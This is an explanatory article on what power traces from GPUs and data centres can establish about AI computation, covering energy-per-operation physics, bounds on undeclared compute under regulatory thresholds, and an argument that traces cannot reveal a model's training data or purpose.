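# Why power traces show how hard computers work but not what the work is for

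## What a power trace records and what people ask of it

A power trace is a series of readings of the electrical power or supply current that a chip, a rack of machines or a whole data centre draws over time. Engineers use these readings to plan cooling and power supply, utilities use them to bill customers, and security researchers have used them for decades to extract secret keys from smart cards. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed that an outside party meter a data centre's electricity to check what its operator says about the AI work inside.

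The usual claim is that a power trace bounds how much a machine computed but rarely shows what it computed. The reasoning is that every operation uses energy, but the same dense arithmetic can train a dangerous model, run a climate simulation or answer users' questions. Judging either part of the claim requires some knowledge of how the machines work and where the meters are.

### Why arithmetic costs energy

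A processor contains billions of transistors, which act as switches. Each time a wire inside the chip changes from 0 to 1 or back, a small amount of charge moves, and its energy ends up as heat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for CMOS, the technology of nearly all modern processors:

P = αCV²f + Pₛ

Here C is the total capacitance of the logic (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), α is the fraction of it that switches in a clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of clock cycles per second. Pₛ is the static power, which the chip draws even when nothing switches.

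If a chip completes a fixed number of operations per cycle, a faster clock raises its operations per second and its switching power in the same proportion. Dividing the switching power by the rate of operations therefore cancels the clock frequency and gives the energy per operation, in joules. In principle, a verifier could then calculate the total number of arithmetic operations in a day by adding up the power over that day, subtracting the overhead for idling and cooling, and dividing by the energy per operation. The weak point is the energy per operation, which varies with number format, data values, memory use and voltage.

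### What a GPU does

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Their speed depends on how many bits represent each number. The A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose units. Its tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, peak at 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

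A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two of them, the chip takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the products. The sum is one entry of the result, and the chip repeats this for every combination of row and column. For two square tables with 4,096 rows each, this takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions in total. The multiplication is "dense" when the tables contain few zeros, so the chip has almost nothing to skip.

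Neural networks mostly perform this operation. One table holds the network's weights, the numbers set during training. The other holds the data passing through the network. In a language model, that table has one row for each token (a word or a piece of a word).

The chip also has to fetch these numbers from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte moved to or from memory. In the example above, with 16-bit numbers, the two tables and their product occupy about 100 million bytes, so the intensity can reach nearly 1,400 operations per byte. If the second table is replaced with a single column, the arithmetic shrinks to about 34 million operations, but the chip still has to read the whole first table, which is about 34 million bytes, so the intensity falls to about one operation per byte.

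An A100 can perform 150 to 200 16-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte, depending on the version of its memory. A job's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. If that number is above the chip's ratio, arithmetic limits the job's speed, and if it is below, memory does. Arithmetic intensity doesn't measure how hard a machine works. A chip running a job with an intensity of one can keep its memory saturated all day and draw a good deal of power, while a chip running a very high-intensity job may be active for only one minute in the hour.

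### Training and inference

Training changes a model's weights by repeating a three-part step many thousands of times.

The forward pass runs a batch of text through the network layer by layer, with a large matrix multiplication at each layer, and predicts every next token. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives an error. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to find how each weight contributed to that error. It needs two multiplications per layer instead of one. One computes the correction to the layer's weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. A backward pass therefore takes about twice the operations of a forward pass, a rule of thumb that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats as a physical constraint. With large batches, arithmetic limits the speed of both passes.

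The optimizer update comes last. For each weight, the chip reads the old value, the correction and usually one or two running averages, does a few operations and writes the results back. This takes very little arithmetic per byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. When many GPUs train one model, they also have to pool their corrections over the network, and their arithmetic units may sit idle while they wait. Because training repeats the same step, the cluster's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, called the iteration cadence, often about once a second.

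Inference means running a trained model without changing it, and in a language model it has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once, so unless the prompt is short, the speed of arithmetic limits this phase. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, along with stored intermediate results for the conversation so far. It performs only about two operations per weight, so the speed of reading memory limits this phase. Operators reduce the problem by decoding for many users together, which lets the chip read the weights once for all of them, but it still has to read each user's stored results separately.

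Arithmetic units and memory draw different amounts of power, so these phases can give a trace different levels and shapes. Any attempt to tell training from inference with an electricity meter depends on those differences. But some training runs include inference. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training now common for language models, the model writes large numbers of answers through ordinary prefill and decode, then learns from the scores they receive.

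### Where the readings come from

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that without instruments, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations. Instruments can record a power trace, but what the trace contains depends heavily on where the power is measured.

The closest reading comes from the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs provide readings, called telemetry counters, through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. On one desktop machine, they also compared the reported power for 49 workloads with the whole system's draw, measured by a smart plug.

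Counters are cheap and measure one chip at a time, but their readings are only as trustworthy as the chip that reports them, and Kimpson and colleagues stress that an operator controls the chips. An outsider who relied on the counters would need a tamper-resistant way to read them and proof that the firmware is unaltered, and neither exists yet. Their alternative is a sensor physically separate from the chips, such as a meter on the power feed, whose readings never pass through the operator's hardware or software.

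A board-level probe is a sensor attached to the supply cable of a single GPU. It can take thousands to millions of readings a second, which is fast enough to follow the stages inside a training step, although the capacitors and voltage regulators on the board smooth out the quickest changes before they reach the cable. Each GPU needs its own probe, and a data hall may hold tens of thousands of GPUs.

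Further up the supply, a rack meter measures the total power drawn by many GPUs and the equipment that serves them, including ordinary processors, network switches and fans. A facility meter covers a hall or a whole site, so its readings also include the cooling plant and the losses in power conversion. Readings at these levels usually come seconds or minutes apart, and electricity billing often uses fifteen-minute totals.

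Slow sampling removes fast patterns from a power trace, while aggregation shrinks the independent fluctuations of separate machines. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a repeating pattern, so a pattern that repeats every second does not show up in one-minute averages. When the power draws of many GPUs vary independently, their fluctuations partly cancel. The combined fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, so for 10,000 GPUs it is a hundredth as large a share of total power as it is for one. When GPUs train a single model in step, their swings add up instead, and a meter far from the chips may still register them if it samples quickly enough.

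### Three questions

People who propose to read power traces want to know one or more of three things. The first is how much a machine computed in a given period. The second is the workload class, which is the broad kind of work (AI training, AI inference or computing unrelated to AI). The third is the purpose of the computation, which includes what a model will be able to do after training.

A household electricity meter can show how much electricity a family used and what kind of appliance used it, but not the purpose. Suppose it records 60 kilowatt-hours more this week than last. Readings every few seconds show a two-kilowatt load that switches on and off for hours, as an oven does under its thermostat, so the type of appliance is fairly clear. We still can't tell whether the family is baking for a wedding or has opened an unlicensed bakery, because the oven heats in the same way for both.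 Knowing that the load is an oven also doesn't tell us how many loaves were baked.

Researchers often address only one of these questions. Kimpson and colleagues ask how much computation ran and explicitly leave out the type of workload. Rahman and Tajdari classify workloads as training, inference or a remainder that includes scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They regard whether a GPU is training a model as the important question for governance. Good results on amount don't guarantee good results on class, or the reverse, and neither team tries to identify the purpose of the work.

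### Why outsiders want to know

Much of the interest in power traces comes from laws and proposals that attach duties to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. From October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025, Executive Order 14110 in the United States required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices.

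No federal requirement has replaced it. At the start of December 2026, Keith still described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would apply only to developers who train models above 10^26 operations. It was under revision in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

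California, New York and Illinois have all adopted the same number in their laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Its duties include publishing a transparency report and reporting serious safety incidents within 15 days. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

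The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission can change this threshold and can also designate models on other grounds. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

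By a rough calculation, a single A100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. At 400 watts, Nvidia's rating for the larger version of the chip, it would use about 36 gigawatt-hours. That figure excludes cooling and the extra electricity needed because real training runs well below peak. Newer chips need less. A site's meter would certainly register this much electricity, but a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses the same amount in about fifteen days, whatever its computers are doing.

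The total therefore has to come with some knowledge of the class of work. Rahman and Tajdari discuss proposals for an international agreement that would monitor large training runs, and restrict or prohibit some of them, while leaving inference unrestricted. Under such an agreement, an outside verifier would have to check the operator's declared work (the workloads it says it is running). A correct total would be of little use if the verifier could not tell which part of it was training.

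The state laws combine these questions. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That work may be spread over several sites and many months, whereas a meter measures the power drawn by everything on one supply cable. The same definition covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It would exclude a weather simulation of 10^26 operations and an equally large model built for one narrow job. The amount of computation doesn't distinguish either one from a general-purpose model, and the narrow model also belongs to the same workload class.

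## Theory: how much computation a trace can establish

### From power to operations

The formula for a chip's power, P = αCV²f + Pₛ, takes a more useful form when the rate of operations replaces the clock frequency:

P = rF + P₀, with r = αCV²/n

Here F is the rate of operations, n is the number of operations per clock cycle and r is the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues call r the exchange rate because it converts operations into joules. P₀ is the overhead, which is the static power plus everything else the machine draws regardless of its arithmetic, such as power for cooling.

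Adding up both sides over a period of time gives

E = r̄N + E₀

where E is the total energy, N is the number of operations, r̄ is their average cost and E₀ is the overhead energy. A power trace supplies only E. Even a verifier who knew the overhead exactly would have one equation with two unknowns. A chip that spends 100 watts on arithmetic may be performing 50 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 100 trillion at 1 picojoule. The trace is the same in both cases.

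A better meter doesn't solve this problem. Random measurement noise averages out over a long period, but the percentage uncertainty in the energy per operation stays the same however long the verifier watches. Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter throughout and still can't recover N. Finer time resolution doesn't help determine the total either, as long as the energy per operation and the overhead can vary freely from moment to moment. Real chips can change their power only so quickly, and they expect that modeling those limits would let a verifier learn somewhat more from a detailed trace, but they leave this to future work.

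The size of the uncertainty depends on what else the verifier knows. An A100 running at its 400-watt rating uses one megajoule in about 42 minutes. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, a 16-bit operation on this chip used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. If the verifier knows the operations were 16-bit, one megajoule corresponds to between 4.6 × 10^17 and 9.1 × 10^17 operations, a factor of two. If the verifier doesn't know the number format, the energy per operation could be anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, and the same megajoule could correspond to between 5.1 × 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^18 operations, a factor of about 25.

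These counts include every operation the hardware executes, which can be more than the task requires. Some training programs, for example, discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and the chip uses energy both times. Kimpson and colleagues also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations in every number format, so an 8-bit integer operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

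### Why the cost per operation varies

The energy per operation depends mainly on the number format, the data values, the location of the data and the supply voltage. To measure the effects of the first three, Kimpson and colleagues repeatedly multiplied two square matrices of 2,048 rows on an A100. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, so they could calculate the energy per operation by dividing the chip's energy counter reading by the total number of operations. They tested every combination of five number formats, six data patterns and two memory arrangements, 60 cases in all. For each factor, they held the other two constant and compared the cases that used the most and least energy per operation.

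| Cause | Range | Highest cost divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | Patterns with much switching to all zeros | 1.88 | Measured |
| Data location | Main memory to on-chip cache | 1.04 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 10% either side of 1 volt | 1.5 | Assumed |

Number format matters most because multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry, just as multiplying them by hand takes more steps. *FPnew* (2020), which describes an open-source arithmetic unit, reports 26.7 picojoules for a combined 64-bit multiplication and addition, and 65% less for the 32-bit version. The energy then roughly halved with each narrower format.

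On the A100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is slower because it doesn't use the tensor cores, and this adds to the difference in energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues' energy figures include a share of the chip's overhead, which is larger per operation when the chip does fewer operations a second. Overhead of 80 watts adds about 4 picojoules to each operation at 19.5 trillion operations a second, but only 0.3 at 247 trillion. Part of the factor of 13.5 therefore reflects speed rather than the energy used by the arithmetic itself.

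Changing the number format can raise a computation's power trace while reducing the energy it uses for the same mathematical task. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying tables of 32-bit numbers on an Nvidia GB200. One uses native 32-bit arithmetic, and the other imitates it with a larger number of 16-bit operations. The native method generally drew less power but took more than twice as long, so the 16-bit method was about 40% more power-efficient on average for tables of 2,048 rows or more.

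Data values affect power because transistors use switching energy only when their inputs change. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied tables of 64-bit numbers with 16,384 rows on an A100. The chip drew about 239 watts when all entries in a table were the same. With random entries, it drew 398 watts and ran 4% slower. Dividing power by speed gives about 12 picojoules per operation in the first case and 21 in the second. The number of zeros was a poor guide to power, since tables that were half zeros drew as much as fully random ones when the zeros were evenly scattered. The inputs still changed at nearly every step.

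Data values can change how much power a computation draws, often without changing its speed. Gregersen and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), found that data values changed the power of a matrix multiplication by nearly 40%. In their main A100 experiments, the running time in a given format stayed the same to within microseconds. Many data sets produce the same average amount of switching, so the effect adds to the uncertainty about the amount of computation but does not identify the data.

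The location of the data had hardly any effect in Kimpson and colleagues' test, but that result depends on the task. Reading a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory on the chip. A large matrix multiplication performs many operations on each number it reads, so it spends little of this energy per operation. Even so, *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 197 watts for one matrix multiplication and 236 watts for another that was divided into the same number of blocks but reused its cached data less. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that data movement took 17.9% of the energy of a large 8-bit multiplication on Nvidia's B200. Liu, Mo and colleagues' own program for the same multiplication reduced that share to 12.6% and total energy by about 5.5%.

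The effect would be much larger in a job with low arithmetic intensity, such as generating text for a single user. The smaller A100's memory delivers 1,555 gigabytes a second, so at one operation per byte the chip can perform at most about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If it drew 200 watts at that rate, each operation would use nearly 130 picojoules, about sixty times the top of the measured 16-bit range. The factor of 25 therefore applies to large matrix multiplications and is too small for AI work in general.

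Kimpson and colleagues did not measure one of the causes, voltage. They lacked permission to fix the chip's clock speed, which determines its voltage, and the clock stayed within 3% of a constant value throughout the tests. They therefore assumed that a typical voltage of about 1 volt can vary by 10% in either direction, and squared the ratio of 1.1 to 0.9 to get about 1.5.

Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, varied the clock speed of four Nvidia models, including the A100, while running molecular simulations and a stress test. Power rose linearly with clock speed up to a point, then more steeply. Voltage may explain this, since Liu and colleagues found that it hardly changes at low clock speeds and climbs sharply near the maximum. A slower clock doesn't always save energy, because the overhead continues for longer. *GreenLLM*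 (2025) reports that on an A100 the energy needed for both prefill and decode first fell and then rose as the clock sped up. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that the newer H100 and H200 generally did more 64-bit matrix arithmetic per joule under tighter power limits. These results support treating voltage as a real source of uncertainty, but they don't provide a measured replacement for the factor of 1.5.

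Multiplying the three measured factors gives about 26, close to the 25-fold range that Kimpson and colleagues observed across all 60 cases. Including the assumed voltage factor would raise the product to about 40, if all four causes can reach their extremes at the same time.

### How accurate the relation is when the workload is known

Most of this range comes from missing information about the work, because the chips behave quite predictably. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the ends of the ranges agreed to within 2 or 3%.

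Liu and colleagues independently tested a model with the same structure as the power equation on later hardware. Their model adds a constant background power to the energy used by each event inside the chip, and scales the energy per event by the square of the voltage. The events include arithmetic operations and bytes moved along each route through memory. Using measured counts of these events, they predicted the energy of matrix operations on a B200 with an average error of 0.69%. Assuming a single fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%.

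Even that cruder estimate is far better than a factor of 25, but it applies to a narrow range of tasks. The chips were mostly running large multiplications near their power limit, on one standard kind of random data. The model needs new coefficients for each individual card and a new calibration when the kind of data changes. Its event counts also come from the chip's own counters, which an outside verifier can't assume are accurate.

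The energy needed per operation also changes from one generation of chips to the next. By Liu and colleagues' figures, an 8-bit operation on the B200 uses about 0.35 to 0.37 picojoules, less than half the lowest value that Kimpson and colleagues recorded in their 60 cases on the A100. A verifier who applied that A100 value to a hall of B200s would underestimate the possible computation by more than half.

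Lee and colleagues predicted power from a description of the workload, without running it, to within about 8% on chips of the A100's generation. Like Liu and colleagues, they calculate power from known work. A verifier has to infer the work from a power reading that many different workloads could produce.

### A bound from energy and capacity

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much computation a machine could have done beyond its declared work, given an energy reading. They assume that the meter is exact and that the declared work really ran in its declared number format. They need these assumptions because a power meter can't confirm on its own that a particular computation took place. They express the result, β, as a fraction of the operations the machine could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format.

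One A100 running at its 16-bit peak for a day could perform 2.7 × 10^19 operations. Suppose the operator declares 42% of that, or about 1.1 × 10^19.

Each declared operation may have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the energy of the declared work is uncertain by about 12.3 megajoules. The overhead is also uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 in five idle states, from a card that no program had yet used to one that had just finished heavy work, and recorded between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. Allowing for 5% meter error widens this range to 41.2 watts, or 3.6 megajoules over the day. Together, these uncertainties leave up to 15.9 megajoules that the verifier can't confidently assign to the declared work or the overhead.

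To convert this energy into an upper bound on operations, the verifier has to divide it by the least energy the chip can use for an additional operation. The researchers estimated this by adding increasing numbers of multiplications to a fixed job in a ten-second window and measuring how steeply the energy rose. An additional 8-bit operation used 0.53 picojoules, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51. This is less than the 0.786 picojoules in their earlier test because it excludes the overhead, which the chip draws anyway. At 0.51 picojoules each, 15.9 megajoules corresponds to about 3.1 × 10^19 operations.

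The chip's speed also limits how much other work it could do. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up at least 42% of the day, leaving at most 58%. In that time, the chip could perform at most 3.1 × 10^19 operations at its 8-bit peak, however much energy was available.

Any additional computation has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one is the bound. In general,

β = the smaller of [h(r₁ − r₂) + ΔP₀/F₁]/r₃ and (1 − h)F₂/F₁

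where h is the declared share of capacity, r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest costs of a declared operation, and r₃ is the lowest cost of an additional one. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, and F₁ and F₂ are the peak rates in the declared format and in the fastest format that the additional work might use.

As the declared share rises, the energy limit rises, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work used. The capacity limit falls, because less of the machine is free. The worst case is a declared share of 42%, where both limits equal 3.1 × 10^19 operations. Dividing that by the chip's daily 16-bit capacity of 2.7 × 10^19 gives the researchers' main result, 1.16.

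A bound above 1 means the reading can't rule out more additional operations than the machine could have done in total in the declared format. This is possible because an A100's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. If the verifier has reason to assume that any additional work would also be 16-bit, the bound falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for frontier model training, because they think it couldn't be done with 8-bit integers.

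The figure of 1.16 is a bound, not an estimate of how much undeclared work takes place or the typical error of a meter. It combines the declared work that takes the least energy, the lowest overhead and the additional work that takes the least energy, but the researchers do not show that a single chip can reach all three at once. It also relies on published peak rates, which are generous. With the speeds that the researchers' own programs achieved, the result would be 0.91. However, they left voltage out of their measured ranges, and including it could widen the bound.

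### What brings the bound down

The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more about the work. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one at a time until the bound reaches 0.059.

The researchers first consider the energy used by the declared work. If the verifier reruns that work on its own hardware, it can measure the energy directly, and the range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. The researchers assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which lowers the bound to 0.34. The variation they found among A100s would put it slightly lower, between 0.29 and 0.32. For hardware from different vendors, they assume a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which would give a bound of about 0.54.

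This step works only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at. Otherwise, the uncertainty about voltage remains, and the bound stays at about 1. The researchers suggest that chips could report their clock speed in a way outsiders can trust, that a site could lock it, or that an antenna beside the rack might detect it. They judge that none of these methods is ready for use, so the figure of 0.34 and everything below it apply to a verifier with better instruments than exist today.

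Assuming that the additional work is useful reduces the bound by the largest proportion. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Each additional operation then used 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in another. With a lower limit of 2.53 picojoules per operation, the same unexplained energy corresponds to only a fifth as many operations, and the bound falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

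The power trace can't justify this assumption, because the assumption is about what kind of work is running, which the trace doesn't show. Kimpson and colleagues state that 2.53 picojoules isn't a minimum for all useful computation. Scaling their energy figure for an 8-bit operation on zeros by their factor for data values gives a lower figure, about 1.5 picojoules, for plain matrix multiplication on busy data. A verifier who can't rule out such work would have to accept a higher bound.

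The final condition excludes overhead readings from cards that no program has used, because a chip that works throughout the period can't have such a low draw. This reduces the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and brings the bound to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains. If the verifier could measure it directly through a trusted channel, the bound would fall to 0.030.

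An external meter would make the overhead harder to estimate. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own counter, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy specification for the counter on this model. A meter on the power feed would also measure conversion losses and cooling. On a cluster of A40 and A100 GPUs, Afzal and colleagues attributed about 27% of each machine's power to fans, networking, storage and other parts that do no computing.

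### Comparison with a simple count of chips

A verifier can also calculate an upper limit on the computation without an electricity meter, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak rate and the time available. For one A100 over a day, this limit is 1.7 × 10^18 operations with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 2.7 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers and 5.4 × 10^19 with 8-bit integers. A verifier who doesn't know which format was used has to use the fastest one. Later chips have similar gaps between formats. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), each processor block of an H100 can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its tensor cores, against 256 32-bit operations in its general-purpose units.

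For a small site, the verifier may need only the ceiling. A thousand A100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations at their 16-bit peak, and five years at their 8-bit peak, so counting the chips is enough to show that such a site could not have completed a training run of that size within a year.

In practice, chips run below this ceiling. Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached 79% of the A100's 16-bit peak and 49% of its 8-bit peak. On newer chips, the available power often limits the speed. Liu and colleagues found that large matrix multiplications push a B200 to its limit of 1,000 watts, after which the chip slows its clock. Its rate of operations is then roughly the power limit divided by the energy per operation.

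A power trace gives a tighter limit than the ceiling mainly when the chips are lightly loaded. Suppose an A100 averages 120 watts for a day. Subtracting the lowest overhead, 59.8 watts, and dividing the remaining energy by 0.51 picojoules per operation gives at most 1.0 × 10^19 operations, about a fifth of the 8-bit ceiling. At an average of 400 watts, the same calculation gives 5.8 × 10^19, which is above the ceiling, so the trace shows that the chip was busy but does not tighten the limit on how much it computed.

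The same pattern holds for Kimpson and colleagues' bound. With a declared share of 10%, capacity alone limits additional work to 1.8 times the machine's 16-bit capacity, and the energy reading lowers that limit to about 0.47 times. With a declared share of 90%, capacity alone limits additional work to 0.2 times, and the energy reading doesn't lower it further. But the declared share is a proportion of peak speed, and real training runs well below peak. A chip that achieves 42% of its peak may be occupied all day, yet this calculation counts the other 58% as spare. A verifier who could establish how long the declared work took would get a tighter limit.

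Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a site with many chips, where the result would also depend on how the operator divides the declared work among them. As a rough illustration, 10,000 A100s running for 100 days can perform up to 2.7 × 10^25 16-bit operations. If the single-chip fractions applied to the whole site, a bound of 1.16 would allow about 3.1 × 10^25 additional operations, about three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A bound of 0.34 would allow about 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and a bound of 0.059 would allow about 1.6 × 10^24.

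## Theory: why purpose leaves no mark of its own

Better knowledge of the chips and the declared work narrows the estimate of how much a machine computed. It does much less to reveal the purpose of the work, and the reason has little to do with the accuracy of the meter. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's shape, the batch size, the number format and the parallel layout (how the operator divides the work among chips) determine the sequence of operations in a training run.
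2. The power that the chips draw follows that sequence.
3. How dangerous the trained model is depends on the data, on the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and on what the model learns.
4. Two runs can share everything in the first premise and differ in everything in the third.
5. Two runs can therefore produce matching power traces although one model is harmless and the other is dangerous.

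The conclusion is only that the traces can match. Showing that a trace rarely reveals purpose also requires showing that such matches are common or easy to arrange. They are easy to arrange, because an operator with a working training program can change the data and leave everything else alone.

The second premise is the weakest. A chip's power draw depends on the numbers it multiplies as well as the sequence of operations, so different data could in principle leave different traces.

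### One model, two data sets

Suppose two developers each train a language model with 7 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, using the same program and 1,000 A100s. The first developer's data set contains ordinary software code. The second developer's includes many worked examples of breaking into computer systems.

Each training step processes 4 million tokens. At about six operations per weight for each token, counting the forward and backward passes, a step takes roughly 1.7 × 10^17 operations. If the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, a step lasts about 1.35 seconds, and the 50,000 steps take about 19 hours. None of these figures depends on the content of the text. The program cuts both data sets into sequences of equal length and turns every token into a row of numbers of the same width, so each matrix multiplication has the same dimensions in both runs.

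The operations can match even when the two runs use different kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model on prompts paired with example answers. The developer often measures the error only on the answers, but the chips still process the prompts in full. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* explains that such a fine-tuning batch differs from an ordinary training batch in its labels and in the number used to average the error. The forward pass and the way chips pool corrections stay the same.

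Preference training allows an even closer match between runs with opposite purposes. Each example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Suppose one answer refuses to help with a cyberattack and the other gives full instructions. Swapping the marks reverses which answer the model is trained to prefer, but both runs process the same text in the same order. At the start, they also multiply the same numbers in the forward pass, and those numbers begin to differ only as training changes the weights.

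The first premise has exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The routing depends on the input, so a change of data can change how evenly the chips share the work. Developers limit this effect by training the router to balance the load and by capping the number of tokens each sub-network accepts. The first premise also fails when a model generates text, because the length of an answer depends on its content.

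### Whether data values could identify a data set

Number format accounts for most of the 25-fold range in energy per operation on the A100, but the two developers use the same format. Data values could still be a clue. Bhalachandra and colleagues measured a 67% difference in power between random and identical entries, which seems large enough to tell two data sets apart.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested a wider range of patterns. They multiplied tables of 2,048 rows on an A100 rated at 300 watts, changing only the entries. Power fell when they sorted the entries, set many of them to zero, or drew them all from a small set of values. When they filled the tables with random numbers from a bell curve, changing the curve's spread hardly affected power, but raising its average reduced power in the floating-point formats.

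A language model multiplies weights and intermediate results, never the raw text. Most networks rescale the intermediate results at each layer, which keeps their spread roughly constant. Processing two large collections of text would therefore probably involve numbers with similar statistics and use similar power, though Gregersen and colleagues tested only artificial data.

Measurements on a newer chip are consistent with this. The Olmo-core report timed two kinds of matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300, changing only the values of the weights. Weights of zero cut the time by 39% in one case and 21% in the other. The times differed by only 2% and 4.5% between random weights drawn from a bell curve and random weights spread evenly over a range. The report warns against using zeros and constants in place of a real model's values. Its comparison comes from a single run with five timed repetitions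 per case and no record of power or clock speed, so the small differences may not be reliable.

A difference in time would still matter to a verifier, because it would change the rhythm of training as well as the power level. One possible cause is that data that cause more switching in the chip push it to its power limit, and it then slows its clock. The Olmo-core team consider this plausible but did not test it.

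Power differences of a few percent are hard to use across chips. Gregersen and colleagues saw their readings shift by up to 10 watts, more than 3% of the card's rating, when they moved the same experiment to another virtual machine. They attribute the shift to manufacturing variation between GPUs. *PACER* (2026), which studies sudden changes in GPU power, also notes that the same matrix multiplication can show different power fluctuations depending on what the chip ran just before it.

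A verifier could avoid some of these problems by recording a baseline on the operator's own chips. With copies of both data sets, it could train on each and compare the average power. If the results differed by a repeatable 1%, a long recording might show which data set the operator was using. But the verifier would already need the right data set, and the operator could interfere with the comparison. Gregersen and colleagues point out that developers can rearrange the neurons within a layer without changing what the network computes. They suggest doing this to save power, but it could also shift a run's power away from the verifier's baseline.

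Data values therefore weaken the second premise, but they don't give a verifier a practical way to identify unknown data. They are least useful in the preference-training example, where the two runs use the same text.

### How many bits a trace can hold

A slow meter also records too few bits to reveal the training data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, or 6,000 readings. At 16 bits per reading, the trace contains 96,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes.

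In the same five minutes, the run in the example above would process about 890 million tokens. Even if compression reduced each token to 4 bits, the text would be about 3.6 billion bits, or about 37,000 times the size of the trace. Different texts must therefore share the same trace, and no method of analysing that trace can distinguish them. A longer recording doesn't help, because the text and the trace grow at the same rate.

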